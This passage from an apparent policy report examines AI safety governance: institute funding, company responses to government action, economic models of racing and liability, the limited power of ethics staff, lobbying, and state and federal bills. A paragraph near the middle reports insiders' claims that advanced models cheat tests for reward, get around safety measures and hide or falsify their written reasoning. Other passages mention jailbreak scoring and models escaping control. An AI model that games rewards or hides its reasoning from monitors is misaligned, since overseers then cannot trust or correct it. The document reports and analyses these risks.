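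| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | No | Voluntary tests |
| China's 2023 measures | Forbidden content, discrimination, privacy | Yes | Routine registration |

### Public and company money

Spending is no easier to compare than laws. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 financial year. The British institute reports funding of £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million, and can also use expensive public computers. Britain has a much smaller economy, and its only leading developer is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but it seems to spend several times as much on this work as the United States.

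None of the leading developers publishes a full safety budget. They disclose only some details, such as OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety work. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. After the June standoff, it also promised the government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. It did not disclose the number of staff or the amount of compute.

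A very rough estimate of safety spending is still possible. Olson guessed that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, each costing $1 million a year in salary and computing, the total is $300 million a year, about three times the two institutes' combined budgets. Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Anthropic alone raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares, so even a generous estimate of safety spending is small next to the money going into the industry.

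There are several reasons not to read too much into such figures:

- Companies and governments count different things. If a company counts all the training that makes its chatbot polite and accurate, its safety budget will look enormous.
- Public safety work extends well beyond the institutes. The NSA's classified tests, the courts and the AI Office all cost money that doesn't appear in the figures above.
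- A million dollars buys different amounts of work. Companies pay far higher salaries than governments do, but they get computing power at cost and don't have to ask anyone for access to their models.
- Companies create the risk. A chemical plant should spend more on preventing explosions than its inspectors spend on visiting it, so a larger company budget doesn't show that the company cares more.

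The share of computing power that each company uses for safety would be more informative, if all companies measured it using a common definition that an auditor could check. Public companies already publish audited accounts, but accounting rules don't require them to report safety spending separately.

### Did companies behave differently afterwards?

Showing that a government changed a company's conduct requires knowing what the company would otherwise have done, and usually nobody does. The release of GPT-5.6 is a rare exception because Altman publicly described OpenAI's original plan. He wrote that it was "bad news" that OpenAI was starting with a limited preview at the government's request "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The request delayed the general release by nearly two weeks. Neither side has said what the government found in that time, so it is not known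 whether the delay made anyone safer.

The action against Fable also changed Anthropic's conduct, though less than it might seem, because the company had already tested the model's safeguards with the American and British institutes before the launch. Afterwards it promised expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, with its engineers working alongside the government's testers. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. A technique scores higher if it adds a lot to what attackers can already do, works for many kinds of attack, needs little skill to use and is easy to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. If the scale had existed in June, the two sides might have settled their disagreement without switching anything off.

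If developers had been sharing their models with the government only because of Biden's order, they should have stopped when Trump revoked it. At least one continued. In June 2026 Anthropic described "nearly two years" of work with American officials on testing before release. The institute's testing had always been voluntary, which helps to explain why it survived. Anthropic also had other reasons to continue. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes with having "materially improved the security of our systems". A company has reason to be polite about governments that might regulate it, but skilled outsiders could plausibly have found faults that its own staff had missed.

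California's law led companies to publish new documents, but it is less clear whether it led them to take new precautions. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published the compliance framework that Calvin criticised. Two months later, it dropped the pause commitment from its older, voluntary policy. A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, but there is no proof that it influenced Anthropic's decision.

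Europe's rules are harder to judge. Between the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 gradings, only Meta improved and four companies got worse, even though the EU's duties for advanced models had begun in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026. But the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the AI Office could punish anyone, so a grading in 2027 will be a fairer test. The institute's index also mostly rewards what companies publish, while the EU's code of practice mainly requires them to send their frameworks to the AI Office. Mistral, which failed partly for publishing so little, could therefore be telling regulators things that the institute's reviewers never saw.

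The evidence, mainly two cases in a single month, suggests that companies respond fastest when officials can stop them from selling something. It doesn't show whether the officials chose the right risk or the right model.

### Lessons from emissions reporting

Disclosure rules might change conduct without stopping any sales, and the best evidence for this comes from climate policy. In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared British companies that had to report with similar companies elsewhere in Europe that did not. It is the source of the 8 percent fall in emissions that Saeri and colleagues cite.

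Simply comparing British emissions before and after the rule would have been misleading, because emissions were changing across Europe anyway. The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (British change) − (change among European peers)

As an invented example, suppose British companies' emissions fell from 100 to 87 while their peers' fell from 100 to 95. The British companies cut 13 and their peers cut 5, so the estimated effect of the rule is a cut of 8. This method works only if the two groups' emissions would have changed by the same amount without the rule. The cuts did not noticeably lower the real companies' profits, which makes it easier to believe that mild public embarrassment was enough to prompt them.

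A similar rule may not work for AI, for several reasons. Large European plants already had to report verified emissions under the EU's carbon market, and the British rule made those figures easier to see and to link to a company's name. AI developers have no such figures to publish, so they can satisfy a disclosure rule by writing longer reports. Delaying a model can also lose customers to a rival, whereas cutting emissions often saves fuel. The study would be hard to repeat for AI because the same few developers sell in both California and Europe, leaving no comparable group outside the rules. A company could also go years without an incident before a catastrophe, so its record may not show how large that risk is.

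The comparison is more promising for product harm, where incidents can be counted. If every large chatbot company had to publish how often its product answers suicidal users badly, using the same measure and outside checks, parents and investors could compare companies much as they compare emissions. Researchers could also see whether the rate of bad answers fell faster after the rule took effect than before.

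## Why a company may do less about safety than the public would choose

As long as chatbot companies don't have to publish how often their products fail suicidal users, they lose less from those failures than the users and their families, who have no say in how much testing a company does. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. Externalities can lead a company to skip safety work that is well worth doing, even if its managers have good intentions and make no mistakes in their calculations.

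### What a safety test is worth

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that answers medical questions. Thorough testing would cost $5 million, and the delay would cost another $10 million because customers would have to do without the chatbot for a few weeks. Untested, the chatbot has a 20 percent chance of doing $200 million worth of harm. Testing would cut that chance to 5 percent, so on average it would prevent

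(0.20 − 0.05) × $200 million = $30 million

worth of harm, for $15 million. The public, which includes the company, would be $15 million better off.

The company, however, may expect to pay for only 30 percent of any harm, through lawsuits and lost business. Testing would then save it $9 million but cost it $15 million, so it would skip the test. It would test only if it expected to pay for more than half of the harm.

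Now suppose a rival is about to launch a similar chatbot, and some customers won't wait. The delay now costs the company $25 million, which brings the total to $30 million, and the company would have to bear all of the harm just to break even. But the extra $15 million is only a transfer, because the rival gains what the company loses. For the public, the test still costs $15 million and prevents $30 million worth of harm. (This assumes that the rival's chatbot is about as safe. If it is more dangerous, the delay also sends patients to a worse product, which is the best reason a careful company has for not falling behind.)

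Making the company pay for all the harm it does would therefore barely be enough. A rule requiring both companies to test would work better, because neither could win the other's customers by skipping the test.

The share of harm that a company pays for depends on the kind of harm. It might pay for most of the damage if its chatbot tells one customer to take the wrong dose, but almost none if thousands of firms stop hiring junior writers because they use the chatbot instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

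### What models of competition predict

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce one of several mathematical models of AI companies competing at the risk of a disaster. The models differ in how much competition reduces safety, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who suffers from a disaster and what companies know about each other.

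*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an influential 2016 model in which several developers in a race each choose a level of safety once. More safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the developer down, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Each developer can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety a little, which encourages the others to do the same. Developers have less reason to cut safety if it barely slows them down, or if they don't much mind a rival winning.

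*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) identifies an assumption behind this "race to the bottom", which is that money spent on responsible development adds less to a company's speed than the same money spent elsewhere. That is plausible for a month spent testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but less so for work that stops a chatbot from inventing facts, since customers want that anyway.

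In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the two forces in the medical chatbot example: harm that a company doesn't pay for and business that it might lose to a rival. The model has three developers and covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When the developers race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent.

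These numbers are only illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to race that fast. The model therefore can't show that real companies race, only how much a common rule would achieve if they did, and why. Averaged over two ways of calculating it, competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, and harm that each developer ignores accounts for the rest. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, competition for the prize accounts for 44 percent.

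If only one developer slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only partway, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. This gives some support to the companies that made their pause commitments depend on what competitors do. Openness would do more in theory. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would all slow to the common pace. But companies actually publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

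Companies might also hold back without any rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. What they do depends on the size of that risk compared with the profits:

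- If the risk is low, both race.
- If it is high, racing flat out no longer pays. The leader goes only so far beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.
- In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

In this model, faster safety research and more patient companies make restraint more likely. But the companies care only about their profits, so a risk that is low by their standards could be much too high for the public. The result is reassuring about dangers that would destroy the industry, but we can infer little from it about a fault that kills some customers and leaves the company in business.

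According to *Racing to Ruin*, two rational competitors stop development at the same point as a monopolist if two conditions hold. Each company must learn immediately when the other stops, and a rival's progress must not change the percentage by which further development would raise a company's own profits. If a rival's progress makes further development more valuable, the competitors may go further than a monopolist would.

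Secrecy and distrust make things worse. Both companies may race forever, which makes a disaster certain in this model, if news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly or if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. More transparency generally helps. At middling levels of trust, however, it can backfire at first, because a company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. These results give companies a selfish reason to want independent evaluators to look at their rivals' unreleased models.

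Slowing down doesn't always reduce danger. In Gan's model, delay helps mostly because it gives safety research time to catch up before the most dangerous AI systems are built. If all systems were equally dangerous each month, regardless of capability, and building a stronger one added no danger, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to the danger.

An experiment with human players suggests that competition can encourage people to take risks even when they alone bear the harm. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that added to their own risk. Players who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe kind. In a similar race described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unlucky player loses the prize and everything earned along the way. Making companies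 liable for all the harm they do might therefore not stop them from gambling when they are losing. However, players in a laboratory have much less to lose than a chief executive, and nobody to talk them out of taking a risk.

### Customers, reputation, insurers and staff

Business customers suffer when a model misbehaves, which gives AI companies a reason to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so in Tsoy's model competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for their industry's total profits. The company that built the underlying model may still spend too little, because it can't charge the agencies for everything a safer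 model is worth to them.

Competition can improve safety when accidents cost companies money. Tsoy's model covers fairly minor errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. A travel agency will complain to its supplier about a rude chatbot, but it has little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone grow a pathogen.

Protecting its reputation gives a company a reason to work on safety, but a reputation suffers only from faults that people hear about. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Many of these people said that long-term profits and the company's reputation were among their main arguments when they asked leaders to fund responsible AI, a broad term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. However, one of the reviewed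 studies found that companies sometimes told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias.

Insurance could help if insurers charged careless companies more. Suppose the maker of the medical chatbot buys insurance for its 30 percent of the harm. If the price is the same whether or not it tests, it has even less reason to test, because the insurer will pay. If the insurer takes $9 million off the price for a tested chatbot, testing still costs the company $6 million more than it saves, as it did without insurance. Insurance can make a company's liability more predictable, but it can't make the company pay for harm that nobody can claim for. Insurers also need a record of past losses to set a price, and no such record exists for catastrophic AI risk. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a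 catastrophe, which suggests that premiums won't do much to prevent one.

Employees who would leave over safety can also put pressure on a company, especially if they are hard to replace. A company that loses a leading researcher may lose months of progress, and the researcher may go to a competitor. But resignations also remove the people most likely to object next time. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September gave the public a warning, but it also left the company with one fewer critic. Managers often regard ethics and safety work as optional, which gives the staff responsible for it much less power.

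### Staff who can measure a problem but not fix it

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies, between February and July 2023. The interviewees could usually measure a problem, because measuring it didn't get in the product team's way. Fixing it might delay the launch or change the product, and the product team decided whether to do that. One scientist brought in to help with a major launch three months away was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

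Product teams often acted when ethics staff argued that a law required a change, or was likely to, or that the change would make the product better. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because a harm that is legal and doesn't annoy users rarely gets attention. This is close to what we would expect from the medical chatbot example, since these arguments work when the harm would also hurt the company.

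Some of the ethics staff didn't want more power. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should make the final decision because they also had to consider cost and what users would gain. That view is reasonable, because a company whose ethics staff could veto anything might never release a useful product. But it depends on product managers giving full weight to harm to outsiders.

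*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) suggests that many managers have little incentive to put responsible AI work ahead of a launch. The study draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who did this work, and about 40 hours of observation at industry talks and events. Colleagues were generally friendly to these workers but put launches first. Product teams often consulted them only at the end, when the model was already trained and any serious change would mean missing a deadline. Frequent reorganisations also made it hard to keep the personal relationships that the work depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months.

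Workers took a personal risk when they raised concerns. One left a company because he expected to be the one who had to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they reacted badly. Academics had repeatedly criticised one part of a large technology company for racially biased algorithms, but a director in that part said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because problems rarely came up at such a well-managed company.

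Resistance to safety work can come from engineers as well as managers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on observation of one organisation during part of 2023. The researchers had planned to improve its templates and checklists for responsible AI, but found that the bigger problem was getting practitioners to engage with such processes at all.

These interviews have limits as evidence. Frustrated people may be more willing to talk, although many others stayed out of Ali and colleagues' study because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. Most of the interviewees worked on issues such as fairness at ordinary technology companies, and people who test models for dangerous abilities at Anthropic or OpenAI may have more influence. The interviews for both studies took place more than three years ago.

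The review by Deng and colleagues is broader and slightly more hopeful, though five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, which has its own responsible AI staff. Before 2023, fairness testing was often done informally by keen employees. Since then, more companies have given people specific jobs and procedures for it. But more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Start-ups found it especially hard to make room for it. Companies have not clearly become more willing to let responsible AI work delay their products.

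### Why a number beats a tester's judgement

Technology companies judge teams by a few figures, such as revenue or daily users, and promotions can depend on them. Safety work is at a disadvantage because it succeeds when harm doesn't happen. An intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to look for proof that leaving a feature alone would lose a company more money than restricting it, but he never saw evidence that concrete. The company measured how much people used its platform, but it had not set up its data to show how that use affected them.

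When the ethics staff did produce a score, engineers often asked what score they had to reach, such as 80 or 85 percent. Often nobody could say, because the law set no standard and people disagreed about what a fair model was. It is hard to block a launch over a score with no pass mark, and harder still over a tester's feeling that something is wrong. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to release the flattering version of ChatGPT despite some testers' unease fits this pattern.

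A tester's vague worry can be worth investigating even if such worries are usually wrong. Suppose one in five is justified, ignoring a justified one leads to $100 million in harm, and investigating delays the launch at a cost of $10 million. Investigating prevents $20 million in harm on average, so it is worth doing. But four times out of five the company will find nothing, and the manager who agreed to the delay will seem to have wasted $10 million. And if the company pays for only 30 percent of the harm, investigating saves it just $6 million on average, less than the delay costs, so overruling the tester is also more profitable.

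Numbers are easier to check than a tester's judgement, which may reflect only a dislike of the model's style. A company could get some of the benefits of both by recording how often each tester's worries prove right. After a few dozen launches, it would have a measure of each tester's judgement.

### Who can stop a launch

The companies' frameworks leave the final decision to people near the top of the company. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides, though the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to inform the board before going ahead. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left approval to internal governance bodies. None of these versions gave the people who run the tests a veto.

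Somebody has to weigh the test results against everything else, which is a good reason to let a chief executive decide. But the chief executive also answers to investors for the cost of a delay, and so is under more pressure than almost anyone to count a rival's gain as a loss. This is a reason to take seriously the Future of Life Institute's recommendation that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the advisory group.

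Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that executives would choose profits over safety, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether.

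The sources were concerned for two technical reasons. First, training rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward, including by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

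An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what thousands of employees think. But they know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies, and their fears are partly about decisions the companies haven't made yet. So far the companies have kept these models back, which counts in their favour.

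However, a company gives up less than it might seem by not releasing a model, because it can still use the model itself. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other math problems. The public still faces some of the danger. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hack of the AI company Hugging Face. If companies keep their best models for their own use, they will lose sales but keep the lead they are all competing for, and outsiders will know even less about the risks.

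### Why some harms get more attention than others

Companies also give some harms more attention than others. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that AI developers and technical researchers overlook chatbot addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities that they hand over to AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords in developers' documents from 2022 to 2025 and in the papers of leading AI conferences. In 2025, about 10 of 18,000 conference papers were about threats to users' thinking or mental health. Keyword searches miss some relevant work, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

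They suggest five reasons for the pattern:

- **Regulatory compliance:** companies deal first with harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination.
- **Corporate incentives:** companies fix what makes customers distrust a product, such as factual errors.
- **Tangibility:** a violent picture is easy to recognise, while the slow loss of a skill is not.
- **Low-hanging fruit:** companies and academics prefer problems on which they can expect quick progress.
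- **Research capture:** universities follow the industry's priorities because the industry has the money, the computers and much of the talent.

Chalkidis and Søgaard say this list is incomplete and "heavily based on our perception". They didn't test it, but other research makes some of the reasons look more plausible than others.

Corporate incentives are the best-supported explanation. They fit Strauss and colleagues' finding that companies publish relatively more than universities on factual errors, which annoy customers, and less on misinformation, which mostly hurts other people. Companies have even less incentive to address addiction, because a company that persuaded heavy users to take a break would lose some of its traffic.

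There is also good evidence that the law influences which risks practitioners prioritize. Privacy came first in all four surveys that Deng and colleagues found comparing practitioners' priorities, and the researchers attribute this largely to privacy law. But legal compliance can't explain all safety work, because developers were testing whether their models could help make biological weapons before any law required such tests.

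Tangibility helps explain why regulators reacted so much faster to Grok's pictures than to ChatGPT's flattery. It is hard to separate from the "low-hanging fruit" explanation, though, because a harm that is easy to recognise is usually easy to test for. Loss of control over AI is a problem for both explanations, because the leading developers do a good deal of research on it even though it is neither tangible nor easy to work on. *Brainrot* leaves loss of control out of its comparison, so its list of explanations didn't have to account for it.

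Research capture may explain what universities study, but not why companies neglect a harm. Another, simpler reason for universities to avoid studying addiction is that they can't see most of the conversations.

The list could also include public blame, which may push a company to do more about safety. Emotional reliance is hard to measure, and reducing it may reduce use of the product, so most of the five reasons would lead us to expect companies to keep neglecting it. OpenAI nevertheless added it to its standard safety tests after Adam Raine's parents sued, though the lawsuit may not fully explain the change.

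New Chinese rules may provide a better test. Chalkidis and Søgaard mention interim measures, announced in 2026, on AI services that imitate people. The measures cover mental health risk assessments, limits on time spent with a chatbot and reminders of reality. If companies that serve China start working on addiction and similar companies elsewhere do not, that would be good evidence that the law matters more than how tangible a harm is.

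## Why government attention rises and falls

Officials, like companies, rarely pay for the harm AI does, but they can lose an election, a budget or a career over it. They mostly focus on harms that could lead to such a loss or that their agency is supposed to prevent. A government can therefore be stricter than companies about one danger and laxer about another, even if no one in it has decided how much safety matters overall.

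### What moves officials

An agency's legal mandate largely determines which harms its staff look for. The National Security Agency tests models for hacking ability because its job includes protecting computer systems and breaking into them. The Federal Trade Commission protects consumers, so in September 2025 it asked seven companies about companion chatbots and children.

The NSA would have no interest in a homework chatbot made by Larkspur, an imaginary company, because the chatbot can't hack into a power station, but the FTC might worry about distressed teenagers. If the chatbot put thousands of private tutors out of work, the Labor Department would count the lost jobs but have no power over it.

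Much of the timing of government attention depends on sudden events. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months and mostly tried to override state safety laws. That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities, and the order on early access to models followed in June. Cyberattacks by AI agents also drove much of Congress's interest in AI that year, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

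Elections also affect government attention, though voters don't necessarily share safety researchers' worries. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. The Democrat who won South Carolina's Senate race had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Politicians who study these results will probably get tougher on data centres, but will learn little about whether voters want AI models tested for biological weapons risks.

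Governments also buy AI and, like other customers, dislike restrictions on what they buy, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 showed. They promote their own industries too. In 2025 the US administration made an AI deal with Gulf states, and Anthropic pushed back against it, as Albergotti reported for Semafor.

Fear of falling behind a rival can make a government both laxer about what its companies sell at home and stricter about who gets their technology abroad. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Abiri notes that Vance also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda.

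These motives help explain why, within four months, the US government fought Anthropic for being too restrictive and then switched off Anthropic's best models for being too dangerous. The Pentagon wanted a model it could use freely, and the Commerce Department, which controls exports, wanted to keep a hacking tool away from foreigners. Anthropic was more cautious than the government about military use but less cautious about releasing Fable.

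### What officials can't see for themselves

Even an official with the right mandate and a strong motive needs to know what a model does. Companies have most of that information, including usage records and internal test results.

Companies can also pay specialists far more than governments can. In 2025 the general pay scale for American civil servants topped out at $195,200. That June, Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Hardly anyone gets such an offer, but if a company specialist costs roughly $1 million a year in salary and computing, the $10 million that Congress set aside for the American institute in 2024 would have paid for ten of them for a year. Pay isn't decisive, since some people accept less to do public work, and Britain has built a strong team of testers.

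This dependence can distort a decision even if nobody lies. An official who applies Learned Hand's test often has to ask the company what a precaution would cost and how likely the harm is. If Larkspur's managers thought their $2 million tests would cost $6 million, an official who couldn't check would let them skip the tests, because the tests would prevent only $5 million of harm on average.

Lobbyists fill some of the gap. Six large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, paid for 324 federal lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). That is about three for every five members of Congress. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. But that total includes anyone who reported AI as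 an issue even once, so many of them probably worked mostly on other issues.

When Australia asked for comments on AI, more individuals (161) than firms (106) replied, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares consultations in three countries. But according to its subtitle, policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens. One possible reason is that citizens can usually offer only opinions, while companies can tell officials what a rule would cost or what their tests found.

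Congress has some ways to learn more than companies choose to share. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a closed-door session with outside experts, including Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the hack of Hugging Face. Before the midterm elections, House Democrats were also preparing to set up a committee on AI if they won the chamber. IAPP reports that the committee would have subpoena power, so it could demand documents that companies would rather keep private.

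### What companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal office that helped collect the comments, the plan was meant to strengthen America's "AI dominance" and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Anyone who wanted stricter rules therefore had to argue for them within a plan that already favoured lighter regulation.

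OpenAI (2025) opened its submission by quoting the president's own order on "global dominance". It went on to warn of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". According to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025), OpenAI asked the government to:

- treat training on copyrighted works as "fair use", which would let developers use them without paying
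- give AI companies relief from state AI rules
- loosen the rules on AI exports

Google made largely the same points in its submission. Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's request for protection from state bills with the many times Altman had "begged for AI regulation".

OpenAI's copyright request combines a public argument with a private interest. If Chinese developers train on everything for free, American developers who pay for books and articles are at some disadvantage. But the change it requested would also save OpenAI a great deal of money at the expense of writers and publishers.

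The requests from OpenAI and Anthropic for federal testing are harder to explain as an attempt to escape oversight. The finished plan, published in July 2025, gave the companies some of what they wanted. It discouraged federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules and gave the American institute the job of evaluating models for national security risks, but it did not address copyright. The administration already wanted less regulation, so the overlap doesn't show that the submissions changed its position.

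### Lobbying and election money

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). These totals vary by source. For the second quarter, POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million.

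The amount a company spends on lobbying also doesn't show whether it supports or opposes a policy. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, more than OpenAI, and lobbied on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

The companies and their leaders oppose each other more openly in elections. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave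 it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for or against him, which was 42 percent of the two networks' spending on primaries. Stan's figures come to about $23 million, nearly two-thirds of it supporting Bores. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety and so was unlikely to be the opponent of regulation that Leading the Future wanted.

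AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But election results may understate its influence. Leading the Future followed a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund to punish candidates who opposed it. Such a fund can work without being spent if legislators drop bills to avoid becoming targets, and nobody can count the bills they never introduced.

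By late June, groups that favoured AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, against $22 million from their opponents, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was therefore wrong about election spending when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### The fights over state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators for several changes, including a ban on the state suing a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then gave the bill lukewarm approval. Elon Musk also supported it, although it would have covered xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered models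 based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

SB 53, which passed a year later, was much milder and relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law would require little new from it and would force less open rivals to publish one too. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules.

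A federal law could undo all this by overriding ("preempting") state laws. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, as Albergotti reported, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze instead. Under the freeze, states could still regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would have binding federal duties.

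State lawmakers feared that federal preemption would take away their power to deal with AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for advanced models so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. That month, Anthropic similarly urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

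### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only by going to a federal court. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

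Independent evaluators would check the developers and report any such risk within 72 hours. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

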